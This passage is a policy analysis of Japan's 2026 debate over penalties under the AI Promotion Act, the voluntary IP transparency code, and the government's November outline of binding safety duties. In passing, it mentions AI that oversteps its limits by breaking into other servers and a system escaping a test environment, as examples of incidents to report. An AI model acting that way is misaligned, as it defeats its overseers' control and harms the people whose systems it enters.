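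Fairness to cooperative companies is probably a better argument for a penalty than deterrence. A company that answers a request spends money on lawyers and engineers, and may reveal faults that lead to guidance or bad publicity. A competitor that ignores the request avoids all this. Seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council made a broader version of this argument in June 2026. In *成長戦略の実現に向けたAI時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Takafumi Ochiai, Makiko Nakamuro, Michiko Ashizawa and colleagues (2026) wrote that Japan's enforcement in digital and AI matters was not always adequate by international standards. They wanted better sanctions and enforcement bodies so that companies would compete on equal terms.

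They complained that some services had in effect launched through the chatbots and agents of large foreign companies without a clear answer on whether they were legal, while new businesses in Japan could wait years for one. They belong to a body whose job is to remove regulation, which makes their support for sanctions somewhat more persuasive. They were not discussing Article 16, though, and one of the seven, Kentaro Kawabe, is a former president of Yahoo Japan, which competes with those foreign companies.

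If Japan cannot enforce the penalty abroad, fairness becomes an argument against it, because a Japanese start-up would pay its fine while the company in Singapore ignored its own. A member of the working group raised this in October 2026, and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, made the same point at its hearing in November. It asked for a system that works the same way wherever a company or its servers are located, 日本時事新聞 reported.

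Requiring companies to appoint an agent in Japan would help with those that intend to stay in the market. The best way to put pressure on the others may be through app stores, payment companies and cloud hosts, which generally require their customers to obey the law. Cloud companies have already acted against deepfake apps that broke their terms. A published order that a company had disobeyed would give these intermediaries a clearer reason to act than an unanswered e-mail. None of this would help with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, if nobody knows who made it, because there would be no one to ask.

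### What answering would cost

Opponents have mostly argued that penalties discourage investment. In October 2026, a working group member explained how more precisely than the government's experts had in 2024, saying that companies become overcautious when they cannot tell whether a rule applies to them.

That argument is good against a vague rule but weaker against a duty to answer specific questions. Still, a forty-page questionnaire can take up much of a month for a developer with five employees, which may reasonably fear that a mistake in its answers is a crime. A minimum number of users before the duty applies, a right to ask for more time, and penalties only for deliberate refusals would address most of these problems.

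Companies disagree about how much regulation they would accept. In submissions to the working group in November 2026, Google warned against a rigid approach to the most advanced AI and wanted any duty to report incidents limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, government supervision, and mutual acceptance of reports between countries. Both companies were discussing severe risks from powerful models, not copied characters. But Google's limit would have the same weakness as Article 16, since the state would again have to wait for harm to occur.

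Large developers already prepare much of this information for the EU and California, so a Japanese request for the same information should add little work. A narrow reporting duty therefore seems unlikely to drive them out of Japan. However, nobody has measured the effect of such a duty, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it.

One alternative to compulsion is to encourage companies to publish voluntary transparency reports, as Fumiko Kudo, Toshiya Jitsuzumi and Arisa Ema recommend in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言* (2026). They argue that large countries differ too much on AI regulation to harmonise their laws soon, and that institutional investors can put pressure on companies in the meantime. Shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023. This approach could work well for listed companies because they care about their investors. It would be much less effective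 against a privately owned image service whose business depends on unlicensed characters. Companies also choose what to include in a voluntary report.

The risk to trade secrets is a more serious objection. A list of training data can reveal how a developer got ahead of its competitors, and a detailed description of a filter can show users how to evade it. SB Intuitions wanted the state to ask only for what it needed and to avoid excessive burdens when the answer involved trade secrets. Civil servants who leak secrets already face up to a year in prison, but that penalty does not determine how the state would handle a rival's freedom-of-information request.

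A penalty could slightly weaken companies' protection against public disclosure of what they report. Japan's information disclosure law specifically exempts material that a company gave voluntarily, at an agency's request, on condition that the agency keep it confidential. A compulsory report would not fit that exemption, so the company would have to rely on the more general one for information whose release would harm its legitimate interests. An amendment to the AI law could easily fix this by including a confidentiality clause.

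Strong confidentiality would disappoint the creators, however. If the Singapore company told the Cabinet Office that it had trained its model on the manga, officials might not be allowed to tell the publisher. The Copyright Act already partly solves this problem, but only in lawsuits, which Japanese rights holders have rarely brought. A court can order a party to produce documents needed to prove infringement, under Article 114-3, and can forbid the other side to use or disclose the secrets in them, under Article 114-6.

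### What information can and cannot stop

The last objection is that requiring companies to answer would not by itself remove any pictures. A company could truthfully report that it had trained on every manga it could find and used no filters, and it would face no penalty.

Supporters can reply that officials need facts before they can act usefully. If the company's answers showed that it blocked characters' English names but not their Japanese ones, the Cabinet Office could recommend a fairly simple fix. If they showed that the company knew of frequent infringements and did nothing, this could count against it in a copyright case. Answers from several companies would also show lawmakers whether voluntary filters work, a question on which the current evidence is anecdotal.

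These benefits depend on the answers being true. All three of the Japanese laws described above punish false reports as well as silence, but an official has to notice that a report is false. Anyone can check a claim about a filter by typing in a character's name and looking at the result, but checking a claim about training data requires access to the company's records and people who can interpret them. The panel's request to double the staff of the AI policy office may therefore matter as much as its request for penalties.

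Requests for information are of more limited use against sexual deepfakes. Information from a large service such as Grok could be valuable, because one change to its settings affects millions of users. But a questionnaire does nothing about a pupil who runs a downloaded program at home and shares the pictures in a closed chat group, and it would not close the gaps in the criminal law on such images.

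## Voluntary rules come first, June to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, the government promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act and published a voluntary code on generative AI and intellectual property, but it did not adopt the LDP panel's proposal for penalties. Under this Principle Code, rights holders can question AI companies directly about training data, whereas only the Cabinet Office would have received the answers under the panel's proposal.

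### The revised Basic Plan

The Cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan on 14 July. The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), discusses the AI Promotion Act in almost the same words as a draft dated 19 June, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). In both, the government commits to carrying out investigations under Article 16 "in a more agile manner" and to continuously reviewing its AI rules, including the Act. Neither version's governance section mentions penalties.

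The LDP panel had also wanted the Cabinet Office to use Article 16 more actively, and the plan adopts the panel's phrase "responsible agile governance". But the plan sets no deadline for the promised review and does not identify any article that might change. The panel wanted penalties for companies that ignore requests, while the plan's reason for the review is the growing risks from the most capable AI systems. The English translation calls these systems "high-performance AI" in June and "highly capable frontier AI" in July, though the difference may only be a translator's choice.

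The bigger changes between June and July concerned people's voices. The July text adds unauthorised voice recordings to its list of recent problems. In it, the government promises guidelines on when copying a voice is unlawful, and a study of whether to amend laws such as the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The government is therefore more specific about possible legislation on voices than about any change to the AI Promotion Act. It also promises to strengthen the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters, but leaves out the panel's target of at least doubling the staff.

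### How the Principle Code came about

The code is older than the penalty proposal. A Cabinet Office group of intellectual property experts met seven times from October 2023 to April 2024. It resumed on 24 October 2025, less than three weeks after the government's request to OpenAI over Sora 2. In December came the first draft, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*. It drew on the transparency and copyright rules in the EU's AI Act and on Japan's Stewardship Code for institutional investors. Investors who sign the Stewardship Code either follow each principle or explain why they do not, an approach known as "comply or explain".

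The public consultation ran until 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments, and the experts held two hearings in April. 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes for 21 April, lists submissions from the newspaper association, the anti-piracy group CODA and the Business Software Alliance, among others. Book and magazine publishers, broadcasters, the record industry and AI companies followed on 23 April, according to 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026). Creative industries were much better represented at these hearings than on the LDP panel's list of speakers. In June the government included work on the code in its annual intellectual property strategy, together with stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights, according to Sekiguchi's *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (2026).

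The experts broadly approved a revised draft on 18 August. Jiji Press' headline, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*, was too strong, because the code is voluntary and the revision had made this more explicit. According to the minutes, 内閣官房's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), the secretariat had added that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to reveal trade secrets or security information. It had also removed the references to the EU's law to avoid misunderstandings, and dropped a planned exception for open-source software that both companies and rights holders had questioned. The government adopted the code on 25 August and began accepting companies' filings on 26 October.

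### What the code asks of companies

The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, covers developers that offer generative AI systems to the public and providers that build such systems into apps or services. It includes foreign companies if people in Japan can use their products. It exempts pure researchers, subcontractors that handle only part of a system, systems that an organisation trains on its own data for its own limited group of users, and industry-specific systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing material.

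**Principle 1** is about general disclosure. A company publishes an outline of its model and how it trained it, the types of data it used, whether it collected them from the web, bought them or generated them, and the names and purposes of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically). It also reports what it does to protect intellectual property, including whether it:

- obeys paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect;
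- tries to avoid pirate sites;
- keeps records of its training for a certain period;
- uses technical measures to prevent infringing output;
- marks its output with watermarks or similar proof of origin;
- has a contact point for rights holders.

An outline can be very brief. In the samples in the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, the entry for data types is "Text, images, audio, video" and the one for web crawling is "Conducted". The sample answer on infringing output is that the company has a filter, with no details of how it works or how often it fails. A company could give this much detail without telling an artist anything about her own work.

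Principles 2 and 3 are about individual questions:

| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Rights holders who are in legal proceedings or preparing them, and their lawyers | People who have generated content with the service |
| What they provide | Evidence of the proceedings, the web address in question, their grounds and their purpose | The content and the prompt, the web address in question, their grounds and their purpose |
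| What the company answers | Whether its training or validation data include that address | Whether its training or validation data include that address |
| Use of the answer in court | Allowed if that is the stated purpose | Not allowed |

The company has to check only information it can easily access. If a provider cannot answer because it uses someone else's model, it names the model's developer. There is no fixed deadline. Companies may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking.

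A company may decline any principle if it explains why, and the Cabinet Office set some standards for these explanations. If a company's only reason is that it does not yet have a system for answering questions, it must say when it expects to have one, and it cannot just cite its own terms of service. Evidence that an answer is technically impossible is sufficient. At the August meeting, the secretariat added that high cost alone would hardly count as an explanation.

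But nobody enforces these standards. The filing form shows that the Cabinet Office checks only whether the company is in business and has published its statement. It does not compare the statement with the code or answer questions from third parties. Companies can also accept only part of the code, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). A company that ignores the code altogether faces no fine, order or public warning, and the only visible consequence is its absence from the government's published list of companies that have filed.

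### A publisher asks about its manga

Suppose a small Tokyo publisher discovers that an American image service can draw a convincing copy of the heroine of one of its manga series. The publisher has posted the first three chapters on its own website, and a pirate site has scans of all 40 chapters.

The publisher first reads the service's disclosures under Principle 1. They contain little about training data but list the company's crawlers, so the publisher can search its own server's records for visits from those crawlers. It might find that one downloaded the three chapters in 2025, but it has no access to the pirate site's records.

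To learn more, the publisher needs to make a request under Principle 2. The publisher's lawyer tells the company in writing that her client is preparing a lawsuit, and includes some evidence of this. She sends the addresses of the sample chapters and the pirate site, and places the generated pictures next to the originals to show why she is asking. She also promises to use the answer only for the lawsuit.

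If the company cooperates, it tells her whether its crawlers covered those two websites or a supplier provided data from them. It does not have to say whether the manga itself is in its training data, and a footnote in the code generally excludes that broader question. If the company confirms that it got data from the pirate site, that would help the publisher show that the pictures were based on its manga. A denial would prove much less, because the company could have copied the same pages from a fan site the lawyer did not know about.

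The company has good reason not to answer, since the publisher may sue it. The code lets a company consider its legal strategy when it is the other party to a dispute. Principle 2 may work better when the publisher is suing someone else, such as a shop that sells posters made with the service. The secretariat mentioned such cases in August.

The publisher could also have an employee generate a picture and ask about it as a user under Principle 3. This principle does not require a planned lawsuit, but the employee would have to promise not to use the answer in court.

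If the company refuses, the publisher can still sue. The code refers to two ways to get information in a lawsuit, both under the Code of Civil Procedure. A party can send the other side written questions under Article 163, but there is no sanction for refusing to answer these either. It can also ask for a court order to produce documents under Article 221. If a party disobeys such an order, the court may accept the other side's claims about what the documents contain.

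### Would companies take it seriously?

Amber V's article on the games site Automaton West, *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026), described the Japanese public as sceptical because the code is not binding. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, some respondents had already asked for the code to be compulsory, and others wanted the government to start work on legislation if a certain number of companies did not follow it. But one respondent argued that disclosure is itself a good deterrent, and another hoped that businesses would use the disclosures to choose their AI suppliers.

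Atsushi Okada, one of the intellectual property experts, had co-written the stricter 2024 draft law. According to the August minutes, he questioned how many companies would voluntarily answer a rights holder once a dispute had begun or was about to begin. He still supported taking a first step, and wanted the government to check regularly how the code was working.

The secretariat replied that it hoped for constructive answers outside the courts, and that some companies in foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without being compelled to. It said the government would have to consider legislation if there was a further need, but did not say how many refusals would establish that need. The Cabinet Office does not review the filings, so it would also need another way to find out whether companies answer individual questions.

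Industry groups welcomed the code's voluntary nature. The Business Software Alliance was pleased that the August draft was explicitly non-binding, protected sensitive information and covered far fewer companies. CCIA (2026), an American technology lobby, had accepted in its comments on the first draft that transparency about training data was a legitimate goal. Eleven Japanese AI companies were more critical. In a joint opinion presented to the Cabinet Office's experts in April, they argued that the draft was out of line with the Hiroshima AI Process and with the EU's AI Act, which has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3. The government removed the draft's references to the EU's law but kept both principles.

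Yosuke Okada, the head of the AI company ABEJA, one of the eleven, found the August version easier to follow. He asked the government not to let the code become an excessive burden in public contracts or in reviews of companies seeking a stock exchange listing. Even without penalties, the code could put pressure on companies if a ministry bought AI services only from those that answer rights holders' questions. The Digital Agency is already considering whether to include the code's contents in its guidelines for the government's use of generative AI.

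This would have little effect on a service that sells mainly to the public. The government expects companies that handle the code well to do better in the market, much as clients can leave investors if they dislike how those investors follow the Stewardship Code. But manga publishers are usually not an image generator's customers, and some of its customers may like it because it copies manga well.

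### The first five companies

春夏冬 reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (2026) that five companies filed on the first day: Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI, ByteDance and xAI were not among them. The first day is a poor measure of participation, and the secretariat warned that filings could take time to appear on its list.

Google published the general information under Principle 1 but declined to follow Principles 2 and 3. It argued that its models do not store their training data or the web addresses the data came from, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used data from a particular address, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets or security information. The first reason is weak, because the code covers the data a company used for training, whether or not the finished model stores it. The lack of a reliable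 lookup system is a better reason, but Google did not say when it might build one.

ABEJA also declined both principles, saying it does not hold the addresses from which its training data were collected. SB Intuitions accepted them. It set up a form for requests and promised to check, as far as it considers reasonable given its records, whether an address is in its training data or their sources. At least one developer therefore considers such checks feasible, although Google probably has far more data to search.

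The critics were partly wrong about foreign companies, since Google responded on the first day to a code it could have ignored. But it refused to answer individual questions, the part of the code that would help publishers find out about their own works. This refusal is acceptable under "comply or explain". Before the filings opened, Digital Minister Furukawa had said the government would monitor them and update the code as needed.

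### AI labels in elections

Japan made a similar choice in an election law of July 2026, which requires labels on AI-generated images but sets no penalty for omitting them. Unlike the Principle Code, the law does not let people opt out by explaining themselves. It is closer to Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, which also creates a duty without a sanction.

The lack of a penalty matters most for deliberate deception. A campaign volunteer who uses AI to illustrate a leaflet will probably add the label once she knows the rule, but someone who fakes a picture of a candidate taking a bribe has no reason to, since the label would reveal that the picture is fake. The forger could still face prosecution under the Public Offices Election Act, which already makes it a crime to publish false information about candidates to stop them from being elected.

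There is a reasonable case against a penalty here. Police who had to decide during a campaign which pictures needed a label could interfere with legitimate political speech, and people might avoid harmless satire for fear of a fine. This objection is much weaker for an information request, because a company that has to explain its filters to the Cabinet Office can still publish whatever it likes.

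## The government's outline of an amendment, November 2026

The Cabinet Office's working group on the AI Promotion Act first met on 28 October 2026. On 27 November, the government presented the outline of a bill with binding duties, orders and penalties, all of which it had deliberately left out of the 2025 law. The penalties would apply to providers of very capable AI systems that could help with cyberattacks or terrorism, or get out of control. They would probably not cover the copied anime characters and deepfakes that the press had linked to the LDP panel's proposal.

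### Why the government wanted binding rules

The government's statements were mostly about the dangerous abilities of advanced AI. In its June draft of the second Basic Plan, it stressed the growing risk of cyberattacks that use AI, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press story. In October, the Cabinet Office set up the working group because it feared that high-performance AI could be misused or behave unexpectedly, seriously endangering people's lives. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government on 9 November, that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules, 日本時事新聞 reported.

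The working group gave its fullest explanation in its draft summary of 18 November. It wrote that since the start of 2026 concern had grown about cyberattacks, about terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons (CBRNE), and about serious harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly. It also noted that California and the EU already impose duties on AI companies, and that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. The group considered it "indispensable" for the government to get information from companies quickly when AI has caused or might cause serious harm. The LDP panel had made much the same argument in May.

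The working group cited uncooperative companies as an argument for binding rules, but the rules it recommended may not address what those companies were asked about. Article 16 covers general trends and cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, so the companies may well have been ignoring questions about deepfakes or copyright, while the recommended rules deal with other dangers. However, the working group did not disclose the subject of the investigations, which could also have been surveys of how developers test their models.

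The government did not present the review as a change of course. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 22 October a new council on AI and digital reform, under Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, listed it among five issues. The list also included how AI affects work that the law reserves for licensed professions and how to treat contracts made by AI agents. The government was also asking companies which regulations stood in their way. On 26 October, the expert panel above the working group discussed what Japan should look like in 2030. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), only 8.9 per cent of the health and care sector and 12.4 per cent of transport and logistics had adopted generative AI. The working group accordingly wrote that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change and that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate.

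### The members and their first meeting

George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member working group. Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai had helped write the 2024 draft law and advised the LDP panel on its white paper. The others were Professor Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo, chief executive Yosuke Okada of ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma of the business federation Keidanren. No member represented publishers, anime studios or victims of deepfakes, although Atsushi Okada was one of the experts behind the Principle Code.

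Akihisa Shiozaki, by then a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting. As an LDP lawmaker in October 2025, he had suggested using Article 16 to demand disclosure from OpenAI over Sora 2. A year later, he told the group that a "flat" debate about whether to strengthen or relax regulation was no longer enough. The LDP panel had made a similar point in its white paper.

Some of the members' ideas went further than the eventual outline. These included emergency orders for cases that affect public safety, and direct penalties (直罰), which punish unsafe conduct without an order first. One member thought the time might have come to require certain disclosures by law. Others wanted to keep the law narrow, and one warned against using AI legislation for risks that data protection or industry laws could deal with.

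### A narrow field for binding law

At the second meeting, on 11 November, the Cabinet Office presented a grid that divided AI systems into those above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into "specific risks" and all others. The Cabinet Office saw a strong need for hard law only where high performance was combined with specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three combinations.

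The Cabinet Office also distinguished companies that provide AI services from the people and companies that use them. It gave priority to providers because existing laws did not deal with their conduct, while criminal and industry laws already covered much of what users might do wrong. It proposed requiring certain providers to take safety measures and report to the state, and giving the state the power to make recommendations and to issue orders backed by penalties.

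Kyodo News described the aim as ensuring that the government could act against malicious companies that refuse to talk to it, according to *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This resembles the LDP panel's phrase about bad-faith operators. But Kyodo also reported that the government had runaway AI and attacks in mind, whereas the panel had not limited its proposal to any particular danger.

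The group held its third meeting by circulating papers. The result was the draft summary of 18 November, which listed five things for the law to include, as 日本時事新聞 reported:

- a duty to take measures that keep people safe from the risks of AI;
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the state to demand reports;
- powers for the state to recommend and order safety measures;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order;
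- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

The group called these penalties "indirect" because a company would commit an offence only if it ignored the government, not simply by developing a dangerous model or having weak safeguards. This is sensible when nobody can specify in advance exactly which safeguards are adequate, but the first company to cause a disaster through carelessness might face no penalty under this law.

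The draft was slightly inconsistent about when a company could be punished. Its list mentions orders, but its explanation of indirect penalties also refers to companies that do not follow a recommendation. The difference matters because companies in Japan can normally decline a recommendation. Press accounts of the later outline agree that the penalty comes after an order.

### Who would have to comply

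The outline of 27 November follows the draft closely. Kyodo News reported that the penalties would apply to companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and provide high-performance AI services capable of causing serious accidents. People who only use AI would not face penalties. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays the Kyodo report, adds that the government has not yet set the detailed criteria.

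According to the November draft, the working group wanted to cover only AI capable of playing a central role in causing serious harm, and it considered excluding services whose specialised purpose makes them low-risk. A program that only reads X-rays would presumably be exempt. The group also wanted to take the number of Japanese users into account so that a company could tell whether it had duties under Japanese law.

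Measuring performance is harder than counting users. The laws in the EU and California use the computing power used to train a model, but a member of the working group pointed out in October that developers will need less of it over time. A fixed threshold would then miss newer models with the same abilities. The member therefore suggested also testing what a model can do. Such tests take longer, and developers could more easily dispute the results.

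Faisal reports that the government would designate "specified service providers" according to their performance and user base, and that the AI Safety Institute would do the technical assessments. Designation would remove most of the uncertainty for companies. Faisal does not say who would decide, but presumably the prime minister would, as the formal head of the Cabinet Office.

Many Japanese companies build products on a model from OpenAI, Google or another developer. The working group thought that the original provider should take the safety measures, and it was reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that only adds an AI system to its product when the law already ensures that system's safety. It is less clear how this would work with open-weight models. If a Japanese company ran such a model on its own servers and the foreign developer offered no service in Japan, the Japanese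 company might be the only provider the government could reach.

The group defined the companies it wanted to regulate as providers of services that process information with AI. The law would therefore seem not to cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even though a working group member had pointed to the lack of rules for development and testing. This could be an important gap. A rule based on the number of Japanese users would also fit a restricted model like Mythos poorly. Anthropic would almost certainly be a designated provider because of its other Claude models, but the bill's wording would determine whether its duties covered a model that few people in Japan could use.

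### Safety measures and incident reports

Under the outline, covered companies would have to take measures so that their AI refuses questions such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent it from overstepping its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to. Faisal reports that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would also have to verify their users.

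These duties specify a result but not a method. That leaves companies free to improve their techniques, but no developer can guarantee that its model will refuse every dangerous request. The government would therefore have to decide how many failures are acceptable, and for which requests. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because people defending a network often ask the same questions as people attacking it. If companies refused all such questions to comply with the law, they would make defenders' work harder, so verifying users may be a better safeguard.

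Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government. According to Faisal, the most serious threats would reach the prime minister. The November draft refers to reports on the occurrence of serious harm, which would presumably include criminals using a chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers. It might not include a system that broke out of a test environment and was stopped before it caused serious harm, though this could be a more useful warning. The government could ask about such a case through its separate power to demand reports, but only if it already knew about the case.

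Unlike Article 16, that power would not depend on an actual infringement, but it would cover only the dangers that the new rules address.

### From a recommendation to a penalty

Jiji Press and Kyodo both describe enforcement that escalates from a recommendation to an order and then a penalty, as in the personal information law. Faisal also describes on-site inspections, penalties for false reports, and a power to publicly name companies that ignore a recommendation or an order.

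Suppose the AI Safety Institute tests a chatbot with four million users in Japan. The chatbot refuses to explain in English how to attack a power grid's control system, but answers the same question in Japanese. The company has not yet committed an offence. The government asks for its test results and recommends that it fix the Japanese version within two weeks. The company replies that everything in the answer is already on the internet, and changes nothing. The government could then publish the company's name and order it to make the change. The company would face the main penalty only if it still refused.

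The company's argument about information on the internet might be right, and the sequence gives the company two chances to make it before anyone mentions a fine. But an attacker could use the chatbot's answers in the meantime. In October, working group members discussed emergency orders that would have shortened the process, but press accounts of the outline do not mention them.

Inspections might also achieve less than they do in a factory or a bank. A foreign developer's Tokyo office may have mostly sales and support staff, while the engineers, training records and servers are in California. Inspectors could question the Tokyo staff, but they could not search a data centre abroad without the other country's consent. Companies' mandatory reports and the AI Safety Institute's own tests are likely to provide more information than inspections.

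### The reported maximum penalties

Faisal, who writes for the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about 628,000 dollars) for businesses that disobey orders and a maximum of one year in prison for individuals. These figures need some caution because the Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News and the Chinese version of Kyodo's report give no amounts. The working group's draft of 18 November had left both the type and size of the penalties open.

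The figures are plausible, however, because they match the penalties for disobeying an order under the personal information law. If the bill follows that model, the prison term would be for the person responsible, such as a manager who decided to ignore the order, and the company would pay the larger fine. It would be hard to imprison an executive in San Francisco. A manager of the Japanese subsidiary would be easier to prosecute, but might have had no say in the decision.

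Nobody has reported a separate penalty amount for failing to answer a demand for information. In the three comparable Japanese laws, the amount is 500,000 yen. The penalty for not answering is the one closest to the LDP panel's original idea, and it might be very small.

The reported maximum fine is also far below the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of roughly 400 billion dollars in 2025, so its ceiling would be about 12 billion dollars, or about 19,000 times the Japanese maximum. Alphabet takes in 100 million yen about every 50 seconds, and 500,000 yen in about a quarter of a second.

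A fixed maximum fine weighs more heavily on small companies. A fine of 100 million yen would be 3 per cent of turnover for a Japanese developer with annual sales of 3.3 billion yen (about 21 million dollars), and 10 per cent for one with sales of 1 billion yen. The EU's maximum, which is at least 15 million euros, is even harsher for companies of this size, but Japan's legislators have more reason to worry about the burden because the government wants more domestic AI developers. Few small developers, though, are likely to have a model powerful enough for the new rules to apply.

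Both figures are maximums, and actual fines in the EU or Japan could be much lower. The EU's maximum is high enough that a large developer would notice the fine in its accounts. Japan would have to rely more on publicity, companies' reluctance to break the law openly, and the possible effect of a criminal conviction on their business with government agencies and banks.

### Could the government punish silence about copied characters?

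Under the outline, a company that ignored a request about copied characters or deepfakes would probably not face a penalty, and a small company almost certainly would not. Kyodo reported that the penalties would apply only to providers of high-performance AI services. Neither the image service in Singapore with 300,000 Japanese subscribers nor the operator of a typical app for undressing people in photographs would be such a provider.

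The amendment might well cover OpenAI and xAI. But if the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI next year which filters it used to stop its video generator from copying *Dragon Ball*, the question would still be a request under Article 16, which OpenAI could ignore without a penalty. The working group wanted binding rules for AI that people misuse in cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, or that behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. It considered a general law on AI risks inappropriate and left problems in particular fields to existing laws and guidelines.

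The exact wording of the bill could change this. Japanese statutes usually let an authority demand reports only to the extent needed to enforce particular provisions. If the bill referred only to the new safety duties, the authority could not use this power to ask about anime. If it referred to the whole Act, the government could argue that it needed the answer to carry out Article 16. That would be surprising after a working group had worked so hard to keep the law narrow, and a company would have good grounds to contest it.

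There is a little more room for some deepfakes because, according to 日本時事新聞, the working group's description of the covered dangers includes など ("and the like") after cyberattacks and terrorism. A realistic fake video of the prime minister announcing an evacuation of Tokyo could cause serious disruption, and officials might ask the company behind the video generator how it had happened. A sexualised picture of a private person does not disrupt society in that sense, however badly it harms the person.

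Criminal law, copyright law and the voluntary Principle Code would still apply. But if the companies that had refused to cooperate under Article 16 were hiding something about copyright or deepfakes, the outline would leave the government in the same position as before.

### How much of the April proposal survived

The government took up the idea of penalties for companies that do not cooperate, but it chose different companies, different dangers and a much stronger set of duties:

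| | LDP panel, April and May | Government, November |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Bad-faith operators that ignore Article 16 requests | Providers of high-performance AI with enough users in Japan |
| Dangers | Infringements of rights, and emergencies in general | Cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and AI that behaves unexpectedly |
| New duties | None specified | Safety measures and reports of serious incidents |
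| Reason for a penalty | Ignoring a request | Disobeying an order, and probably failing to report |
| Amount | None suggested | Reportedly up to 100 million yen and one year in prison |
| Copied characters | More active requests for explanations | Existing laws and guidelines |
| AI Safety Institute | Stronger, with tests by agreement with developers | A larger role, including assessments of safeguards |

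The government proposed less than the panel had wanted on information requests. The panel's request concerned Article 16, and neither the November draft nor press accounts of the outline mention adding a penalty to that article. The government went well beyond the panel on safety, where the panel had asked only for further study of whether important providers should have to report on their safety measures.

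The outline resembles the 2024 draft law more than the April proposal. The 2024 draft also had designated companies, duties to make AI safe, reports, inspections, orders and criminal penalties. The three people who worked on all three texts are an obvious link, though the EU's law and American state laws also gave the government examples to follow. The main difference is that the 2024 draft would have required designated developers to report regularly, while the working group's list contains only reports of serious harm and reports that the state demands.

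The April proposal still had some influence. The working group cited the non-cooperation that the panel had complained about, and it accepted that penalties were needed to make the government's requests for information effective. The government might have reached this conclusion anyway after the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks. Without minutes that connect the conclusion to the proposal, the party's influence is difficult to separate from that of events.

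### Objections from companies and experts

Six companies spoke at the working group's hearing on 11 November: the Japanese companies NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, as well as Google and the Japanese subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI, so outsiders do not know what OpenAI thinks of the law. Jiji Press believes the government wrote it with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

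Google wanted to avoid duties that apply before an AI system is released. The outline seems to impose none, since nobody has reported a requirement for approval or a safety report before release, though a company would still need its safeguards in place when it started the service. Google also wanted AI incident reports to fit in with existing cyber incident reports, and the working group agreed that companies should not have to report the same thing twice.

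The working group did not accept Google's proposal to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also rejected applying the same safety standards to companies of all sizes, because its rules depend on performance and the number of Japanese users. Google's argument on this second point has some merit, since a small developer with a very dangerous model could have too few users in Japan for the rules to apply.

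The binding rules that Anthropic's subsidiary supported included a risk report every six months. Anthropic proposed the rules only for companies at the frontier, which can mostly afford them, so there is less reason to suspect it of supporting rules that smaller competitors would find expensive. The working group did not include regular reports in its list. It was more receptive to Anthropic's wish for tests and reports that count in several countries, and promised to consider the burden on companies that also have to follow foreign laws. Anthropic also wanted the reports that developers submit voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the Japanese duty. This would save work only if those reports contain what the government needs.

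Several objections about foreign companies remain partly unanswered. SB Intuitions had asked for equal treatment, and the working group wrote that the law should "naturally" cover foreign services with enough use in Japan. Faisal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek could all fall within the law. The draft does not explain how the government would collect a fine from a company without assets in Japan, and press accounts of the outline do not mention a duty to appoint a representative there. The focus on very capable AI services reduces this problem, because the companies that offer them tend to have Japanese offices and customers.

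In October, a member of the working group also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer is unknown. The outline contains no evident solution, and probably no Japanese law could provide one, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

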